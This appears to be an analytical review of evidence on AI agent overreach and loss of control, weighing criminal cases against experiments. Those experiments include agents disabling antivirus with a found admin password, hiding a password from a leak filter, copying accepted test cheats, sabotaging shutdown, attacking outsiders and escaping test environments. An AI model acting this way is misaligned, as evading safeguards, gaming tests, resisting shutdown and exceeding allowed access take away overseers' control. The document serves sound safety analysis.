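In the second job, a backup agent that had been ordered not to accept errors found an administrator password and used it to turn off antivirus software that was blocking a download. In the third, two agents writing a social media post disguised a password so that a filter for leaked secrets would miss it.

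Irregular suggests four contributing factors: broad access to tools, instructions to be persistent, error messages that prompt the agent to look for a workaround, and agents urging each other on. The experiment can't separate their effects, because Irregular doesn't report running the same jobs with neutral instructions. Irregular also gives no run counts, though it says the agents refused in most runs of the third job.

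Irregular's shorter summary says that the research involved no adversarial prompting, but that is true only of the wiki case. In the backup case, the download was malware that an intruder had requested. In the third case, a malicious user asked for a post containing login details and falsely claimed that management had approved it. These two cases resemble takeovers of a lawful agent, although the agents worked out for themselves how to get past the firm's defences. The wiki case shows that an agent under pressure can turn an ordinary request into a break-in, but it does not show that the pressure caused the break-in.

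### Long unattended runs

*Agents of Chaos* describes an experiment in which OpenClaw agents ran around the clock for two weeks in February 2026. The agents had email accounts, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty AI researchers used them and tried to make them fail.

In one test, a person asked an agent to keep checking a file. The agent started two background programs with no end condition and announced that the setup was complete. In another test, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages. They continued for at least nine days and used only about 60,000 tokens, the small units of text that models process, but one of them had also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. Both tests show that a brief request can leave a process running long after the person who made it has lost interest.

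The researchers wanted to show that such failures could happen, not measure how often, so they had no comparison group. The agents were also less independent than "around the clock" suggests. People initiated most of their actions, scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Before the nine-day test, the agents' owner panicked at what looked like an endless loop and shut one of them down, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. An investigator reading a criminal's log could also mistake prompted actions for independent ones if the human's messages were missing.

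The UK AI Security Institute's replay of its July incident is better evidence about an agent deep into a long task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to submit malicious code to a real software maintainer. They gave it simulated tools and a summary of its work, and added up to 16 statements to the summary indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no added statements to all 16.

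The statements did not lower Mythos 5's attack rate. With all 16 in place, it continued the attack in every run. Yet with only about four in place, the model usually answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much more effect, although Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This fits the Tencent results better than it seems to, because Tencent's researchers restored prohibitions, whereas most of the statements added in the replay were facts from which the model should have inferred one. For Mythos 5, at least, a direct order was mostly enough, while knowing that the target was a stranger was not. Operators usually put such an order in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary, and it might work better there.

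The replay began in the middle of an attack, so it tests what makes the model stop but can't show why the attack started. It does give one clue about the effect of long runs. In the 25 runs with all 16 statements, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every step, and it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Like Anthropic, they suspect biased reasoning, and all the clearly invalid arguments they identified favoured continuing the attack. For example, models took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fake, but many human programmers have such files.

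### Many agents together

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face after exchanging tens of thousands of messages and files, which raises the question of whether agents learn bad conduct from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade them to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had broken an explicit rule. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, about 80 percent of them running on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

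Only 7 percent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then showed agents an identical cheat and changed only the label. Fewer agents copied the cheat when it was labeled "rejected", but most still did. When an AI reviewer judged the work, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated.

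Agents sometimes cheated without an example to follow. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. An operator who judges every step by whether it works may send a similar message.

Vaid also planted one cheater in each of a set of 256-agent networks. Over three rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent, but only to 12 percent when honest agents gave warnings. The effect could carry over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen cheating accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of the others. This carryover largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes.

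These comparisons are unusually well controlled, but the rule-breaking harmed nobody, every task was a programming problem, and Vaid supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments. The result also depends on the model, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Among the criminal cases, BOSSAI had many agents but no direct channel between them. For now, Vaid's findings probably apply more to lawful teams of agents than to most criminals' agents.

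### Whether the settings invited the behaviour

A sceptic could object that the researchers designed their experiments in ways that led to these results. Irregular told an agent not to take no for an answer, Tencent's researchers made a forbidden action available, and Vaid made honest success impossible. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* raises the same objection to the British institute's original test, arguing that such tests usually set up a path for an attack.

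AISI partly agrees, admitting that design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities*, 2026). In its *Incident Report*, AISI says it uses "deliberately permissive conditions" to find out what models can do. According to Anthropic, internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests.

The objection is right about the absolute rates. The researchers chose tasks that would reveal the problem, so none of these percentages predicts how often an office agent will overreach. The objection is much weaker against comparisons in which both groups had the same opportunity to overreach. Tencent's agents could take a forbidden action in both the 9 percent and the 55 percent condition, so the availability of that action can't explain the difference.

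The institute's researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, with the filters that normally block hacking turned off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 and 7 percent, and the other four models in 1 percent or fewer. The setting made these attacks possible, but the models' own tendencies and abilities must account for much of the difference. A low rate isn't always a sign of restraint. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mainly cited practical obstacles in their reasoning, not the harm to others.

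Irregular answers the objection by saying that its instructions follow standard practice and that companies could plausibly build agents like these. This is believable, but Irregular provides no survey of the instructions companies actually write. The lack of a comparison with neutral instructions is a bigger weakness than the instructions' tone. The objection is weak for criminal deployments, because criminals do write such prompts and switch off approvals.

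The worry that models recognise a simulation is harder to answer. A model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely, while one that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better than usual. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Mythos 5 suspected a test of its conduct in about 2 percent of runs. Later Claude models did so much more often, so their better results may not reflect better behaviour outside the laboratory.

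Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 had said this when real people were involved, so its belief was no safeguard. The argument is convincing for Mythos 5 but weaker for Astra, because an agent that correctly identifies a fake target might still be careful with real ones.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

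A condition can be present in an experiment without being tested, because a test requires comparable runs without it.

| Condition in criminal cases | Closest experiment | Did the researchers vary it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing limits | *The Missing Boundary* | Yes |
| Vague goal | Ji and colleagues | Yes |
| Pressure to finish | *The Missing Boundary*; Irregular | Yes in the first, no in the second |
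| Long unattended run | *Agents of Chaos*; Järviniemi and colleagues | No |
| Many agents together | Vaid | Yes |
| Approvals switched off | Ji and colleagues | No; approvals were off in every run |
| Model altered to remove refusals | None | No |
| Operator who wants harm | None | No |

The gap on approvals matters most for lawful firms, since weak oversight is the condition they are most likely to share with criminals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a study in which people supervised an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Because the researchers scripted the actions, the study can show whether people catch overreach, but not whether an agent attempts less of it when somebody is watching.

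None of these experiments used a model altered to remove its refusals, as BOSSAI's operator did. The British institute turned off its models' hacking filters, but those are separate from the models' training, which it left unchanged. The Toronto researchers' worm also ran on an unmodified model. A direct test would give the same legitimate office tasks, with the same written limits, to an open-weight model and a copy with its refusals removed. This wouldn't require simulating a crime. If the altered copy broke the limits more often, some of the overreach in cases like BOSSAI would be due to the alteration, and lawful firms would have less reason to expect similar overreach from their own agents.

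Testing the effect of a malicious operator is harder. The malicious users in Irregular's scenarios don't count as operators, because the agents belonged to the company those users were trying to harm. Researchers could test the effect by telling an agent on a closed network to copy a set of files without changing the originals. The job would be a theft in half of the runs and a backup in the other half. Both operators would want the originals left intact, so deleting them would be overreach in either case.

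An ordinary model would refuse some of the thefts, so the remaining runs would show only how it behaves when it is most compliant. An altered model would avoid this problem, but the result might apply only to altered models. The experiment would therefore need both models and both purposes, and it would need to count refusals separately from runs in which the agent did the job and kept to its limits.

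## Deciding how far the cases should change expectations

Neither controlled experiments nor counts of published criminal cases can show how often criminals' agents overreach. The cases come from real operations, but investigators see only a small and unusual part of what criminals do.

### How publication distorts a count

Suppose criminals run 1,000 operations with AI agents, and the agent overreaches in 20 of them. Overreach tends to cause problems that people notice, so half of those 20 operations appear in a published report, compared with 5 percent of the other 980. The public then sees 59 reports, and 10 of them (17 percent) describe overreach, although it happened in only 2 percent of operations.

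The odds of overreach in the reports equal the true odds multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates. Here the true odds are 1 to 49 and the ratio is 10, so the odds in the reports are 10 to 49. Dividing the odds in the reports by the ratio would recover the true odds, but nobody knows the ratio for criminals' agents.

It could easily be well above 1, because the operators who expose their servers probably also supervise least. Security companies also have more reason to write about an agent that wiped a database than about one that quietly copied files.

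Other kinds of overreach stay hidden. A skilled operator leaves no logs for strangers to find, and one who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no provider watching. Investigators may also study an operation closely and still miss the overreach, because the records don't include what the operator asked for. Suppose agents overreach quietly in 200 of 1,000 operations, and investigators report on 5 percent of operations whether or not the agent overreached. Ten of their 50 reports then concern an operation with overreach. If the records reveal it in only two of those ten, the published rate is 4 percent, although the true rate is 20 percent.

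Counts of lawful incidents have the same weakness. The Loss of Control Observatory, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs with British government funding, relies on what users post on X. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the observatory logged more than 300 cases in July, almost double June's total. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, June 2026), a study of detection methods, reports that the observatory found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal, in more than 183,000 transcripts publicly shared between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over that period.

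Neither figure is a rate, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions people didn't post about. Reports could have risen because agents behaved worse, more people used them, or more people thought their experience worth posting. In July OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and the attack on Hugging Face was in the news, so any of these could explain part of the doubling.

Anthropic avoided the problem when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, because it counted uneventful runs as well as dramatic ones. Nobody can do that for crime in general, but an AI provider could randomly sample the accounts it has banned for hacking and publish what share involved overreach. That would be the first figure on criminal use with a known denominator, though it would leave out other companies' models and private ones.

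### What the absence of a disaster can show

No published criminal case involves loss of control in the strict sense, but a small number of cases offers little reassurance. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level, according to a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*.

The rule estimates the highest rate *p* at which a clean record would still be plausible. The chance of no events in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. With 30 cases, the limit is about 10 percent (9.5 percent without the approximation).

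Bringing the limit down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean cases. Even that rate would be alarming for an outcome that may be permanent. The public ledger of AI-assisted attacks lists 177 for 2026 up to mid-November, or roughly 200 a year. If one in 1,000 led to such an outcome, it would happen about once every five years among listed attacks alone.

The rule also assumes that cases are independent, but real ones often share a model, an agent program or an operator. *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, by the risk-management company Chaos Labs, describes the July incident in a UK AI Security Institute test. One agent exposed an access token for a code-hosting account. Agents in separate runs found the token, took over the account and used it to leave each other messages, so the ten affected runs were partly a single event. Similarly, we would learn less from thirty intrusions that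 all used versions of Claude Code than from thirty that used unrelated systems.

Published cases aren't a random sample either, because investigators mostly write about operations that somebody found. This bias matters less for strict loss of control than for overreach, since an AI system that was extremely hard to bring back under control would be difficult to keep secret for long. The lack of any such event anywhere in the world is better evidence than its absence from 30 reports. But it covers only the models and deployments that have existed so far, and the models are changing quickly.

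### What the same cases do for two different claims

The cases might support the claim that agents often overreach when supervision is weak, and also the claim that agents will one day escape all human control. How much they support each claim depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing such cases if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing them if it is false. Multiplying the odds we gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds we should give it afterwards.

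The probabilities in this table are invented. The evidence is a public record like the current one, with some false reports, some drastic shortcuts and a few acts that may have gone beyond what the operator wanted.

| Claim | Chance of this record if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents often overreach under weak supervision | 90% | 30% | 3 | 50% | 75% |
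| Agents will escape all human control | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 5% | 6% |

The ratio for escape is close to 1 because agents would break firewalls and invent results even if people could always stop them. To escape, an agent would also have to resist being stopped, keep itself running without an operator's money, and spread faster than defenders could remove it. The criminal cases contain very little evidence about any of these, and none clearly shows an operator trying and failing to stop an agent.

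Adding more cases of the same kind adds little evidence, because once we know that agents sometimes take destructive shortcuts, a tenth example is about as likely whether or not agents will ever escape. Treating ten cases as independent and multiplying together ten ratios of 1.2 would wrongly give a combined ratio of about 6 and raise a 5 percent belief to 25 percent.

The ratio of 3 for overreach may also be too high. If almost every mishap gets published, we might see a record like this even if overreach were rare. Raising the 30 percent in the table to 60 percent lowers the ratio to 1.5 and the resulting belief from 75 to 60 percent. The record also lacks a comparison group of closely supervised criminals, so it can't show that weak supervision caused the failures. The experiments with missing limits and vague goals are stronger evidence for the claim than the criminal cases, though they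 didn't test closer supervision.

Better evidence about escape would come from cases where somebody orders an agent to stop. Gruetzemacher treats laboratory findings of scheming, deception and resistance to shutdown as reasons to take loss of control seriously in the near term. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes one such experiment by the research group Palisade. In its first trials, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could continue its task. Some models did this even when told to allow the shutdown, and clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but didn't eliminate it. This was a closed test of a model that is now old, but it examined whether an agent could be stopped, which the firewall case does not. A criminal's log showing that an agent kept working from another machine after its operator ordered it to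 stop would be far stronger evidence than anything published so far.

A small change in belief doesn't settle how much to spend on precautions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. On that view, there were already strong reasons for precautions, whether or not the criminal cases raise the probability.

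### Whether the criminal cases came early

Failures mostly appeared in lawful deployments before criminal ones, so the dates generally don't support calling criminal deployments early evidence. Three of the lawful cases in the table come from *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026), a commentary published on 27 March 2026 by a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal.

| Conduct | Lawful case | Criminal case | Which came first |
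|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys data or breaks a system during a job | Replit's agent, July 2025 | Energy utility's firewall, June 2026 | Lawful |
| Gives its operator false results | Replit's agent, July 2025 | Chinese espionage campaign, September 2025 | Lawful |
| Ignores an order to stop | Email agent of a Meta safety director, by March 2026 | None clear | Lawful |
| Takes computing power without permission | Agent in China mines cryptocurrency, by March 2026 | None clear | Lawful |
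| Turns on an outsider | Agent publishes an attack on a software engineer, by March 2026 | None clear, since operators wanted victims | Lawful |
| Breaks into real organisations with little supervision | Anthropic's hacking tests, 2026 | Data extortionist, by August 2025 | Criminal |

An older case could still turn up and change the order, and some of the Talos logs have no public dates. Krueger gives few details of his three cases, so it isn't clear, for example, what the software engineer's attacker had been told to do. But destructive mistakes came first by a wide margin. Bollinger and colleagues describe another one from December 2025, about six months before the firewall failed. An Amazon Web Services coding agent with a routine bug to fix deleted and rebuilt a live system, and the service was down for 13 hours.

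Break-ins were the only behaviour that appeared in criminal use first, and the criminals' break-ins weren't control failures, because the operators wanted them. They did give early warning of what agents could do. By August 2025, an extortionist's agent was breaking into real organisations on orders. Anthropic's test agents did so by accident in 2026. The company disclosed three of these incidents in July, the earliest from April, and a fourth, which its first search had missed, dates from January. A developer who had read about the extortionist had good reason to check whether its own test agents could reach the internet.

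Harm that spreads beyond the attacker's plan happened earlier than either column shows. In *Control. Ownership. Perspective*, Martin calls the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 malicious accidents, but Western governments still held North Korea and Russia responsible for them.

### Warning levels

Krueger's examples and the test incidents worry people partly because they look like steps towards something worse. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues tried to judge this more systematically for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They borrowed a method from Cold War intelligence analysts, who watched for signs of a coming attack, such as troop movements. An *indicator* is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an *indication* is documented evidence that it has occurred.

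They chose seven indicators:

- scheming
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended
- drift, a gradual loss of the behaviour that training instilled

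The indications then determine a warning level.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
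| 5 | Control mechanisms and corrective measures fail, with harm at scale |

The February report took no position on the current level. According to an online summary, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", unlike evidence of malicious use. Six months later, the same organisation's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put the incidents in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and the British institute's tests at Level 2, on the grounds that they had reached real systems and all involved acquiring resources without authorisation.

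Level 2 seems low by the scheme's own wording. The think tank found three indicators in the British case: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. Two indicators in the same system meet a criterion for Level 3, and three in one case meet a criterion for Level 4. However, Level 4 may require all its criteria together, and the British institute found no resulting harm. One could also argue for Level 1 because every incident began in an evaluation. The assessment left out destructive mistakes in ordinary work, such as those at Replit and Amazon. Including them would strengthen the case for Level 3.

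*The Loss of Control Playbook* divides events by how severe and lasting the damage is, so it would probably class all of these cases as deviations. A warning level measures something different, and it isn't a probability of disaster. Military analysts could check their indicators against earlier wars, but nobody has seen a strict loss of control, so nobody knows which of the seven behaviours would come before one, or how often they occur without one following.

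Applying the indicators to criminal use also requires knowing what the operator wanted. An agent that steals passwords for a thief acquires resources without the victim's permission, but it does what its operator wants. If that counted as an indication, almost every AI-assisted theft would be a sign of lost control. The results that Claude made up for its Chinese state-sponsored operators are a better candidate for such a sign, since the operators had no reason to want them.

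### Looking for uncontrolled agents from outside

Bollinger and colleagues asked whether people with no special access to AI companies could detect a system that had escaped human control. They interviewed 14 experts and developed two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes its developer and gathers computing power and money, causing significant harm. In the other, an institution gives an agent legitimate access to important systems, and the agent's decisions gradually depart from what the institution intended. The researchers consider the second scenario the nearer danger because it needs no new capabilities.

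They recommend starting with three kinds of evidence: transcripts that users share, unexpected connections or copies across cloud infrastructure, and differences between a system's reports to its operators and its actions. They think the most reliable approach is to monitor traffic to the few companies that run the most capable models, because an agent using such a model must send its queries to one of them.

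A June 2026 paper says its frameworks haven't been validated against real incidents "because none have been confirmed". This presumably refers only to the graver scenarios, since the paper also describes agents exceeding their limits in the Amazon outage and the observatory's 698 incidents. About two weeks later, OpenAI's test agents got onto the internet and started the series of events that ended inside Hugging Face. According to the think tank, the agents took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days and improvised a way to store their progress on public file-sharing services.

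The July attack fits only the start of the escape scenario. The agents left their test environment and took resources that nobody had granted them, but they did not establish themselves beyond OpenAI's reach or cause harm on the scale the scenario describes. Strict loss of control is therefore still unconfirmed. The sentence is out of date only in that researchers now have real incidents on which to test their detection methods.

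At first look, access to private data seems to matter a great deal. Hugging Face found the intruders with its own defences, the British institute noticed suspicious traffic leaving one of its test machines, and Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. Watching the traffic to model providers would have added little in OpenAI's case, because the agents were running on OpenAI's own models. Bollinger and colleagues anticipated part of this. They described open sources as complementary and warned that outsiders see less as agents move onto private machines. In December, Verma argued in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that detection had still not kept pace with what AI can do.

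Their study excludes malicious use by humans, but a working detector couldn't exclude it. A thief's agent and an agent under nobody's control might both rent servers, open unexpected connections and work through the night. Criminals already run many agents, and nobody has confirmed a case of an agent beyond all control, so criminals' agents would set off most of the alarms. Researchers could use the criminal cases to find out which traces show that a human is in charge.

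### The dispute over the 2026 incidents

Krueger concluded from his three cases that "Three in three weeks is a pattern," but the count alone is weak evidence of one. If people ran a million agent sessions a day, a fault that occurred once in seven million sessions would produce about three cases in three weeks. His cases also have little in common beyond an agent doing something unwelcome.

Krueger has a better argument that doesn't depend on counting. Current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe, and developers don't understand their models well enough to establish safety without such tests. The Meta safety director had told her agent not to act without approval, and it kept deleting her emails after she told it to stop. Krueger wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, enforced by controlling the chips. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book on the danger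 of human extinction from AI, drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face attack. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him calling it a "warning shot" against making models smarter.

In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks that people alarmed by the incidents misunderstand them. He attributes the incidents to how agents are built. A language model produces plausible text, and a program acts on it for days with nobody watching. A plan to steal the answers to a test is plausible even though no junior engineer would think it acceptable. The agent can carry out that plan without a hidden agenda, and Newport blames the companies that left it running. He points out that Tesla's driving software and Meta's Diplomacy-playing system have never started pursuing other goals.

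Those systems have a much narrower range of actions, so the comparison shows less than he suggests. He also makes the agents' conduct sound more random than it was. Training had rewarded OpenAI's models for similar shortcuts, and Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers replayed its run. An agent can have a stable tendency without a secret plan, and lacking one wouldn't make it easier to stop.

Newport's explanation nevertheless fits the criminal cases well. A thief who switches off approvals and leaves the agent unattended has built the kind of system Newport calls negligent. Newport and Krueger would both expect such an agent to overreach. They disagree about escape, and the criminal cases do least to settle that question.

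Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is sceptical for another reason. He wrote in August that the incidents came from highly artificial tests with the normal safeguards removed, that the harm was negligible, and that a suspected Iranian attack on American water supplies deserved more attention. He wants an agent's owner to be accountable for whatever it does. He is right about the harm in those tests. He also thought the conditions were unlikely to recur outside testing for now, but criminals had already reproduced several of them. Their agents worked on live networks with approvals off, and some ran on models with their safety training removed. The best-supported part of Martin's argument is that criminals mostly lacked the strongest models.

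Some of the disagreement is about wording. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) says it is unhelpful to treat agents as people by calling them "rogue", but it also reports researchers' calls for a slowdown. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's question of who stays in control as agents gain autonomy, and suggests that the answer may be "no one". None of the incidents supports that answer in the strict sense. The British institute, for instance, stopped every active run once it had traced the suspicious traffic.

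Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, agree with security specialists that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also agree with safety researchers that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem, and they want more money spent on technical limits and monitoring than on giving models better goals. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and that they underestimated how fast hacking abilities could improve. Their remedy suits companies that can be made liable for their agents, but criminals won't install the monitoring, so protection against criminals' agents depends on the people who defend the targets.

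Kapoor and Narayanan also find some reassurance in the timing. Agents' misconduct became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which supports their view that such dangers grow gradually enough for society to react. But people mostly find the agents that are bad at hiding. The large reviews of stored transcripts reduce this problem, because the developer's system records what an agent does even if the agent tries to hide it. No such record exists for agents on private machines. If investigators found one that had been running unnoticed for months after its operator lost track of it, that would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's view, and it would be the first criminal case to provide much evidence about escape.
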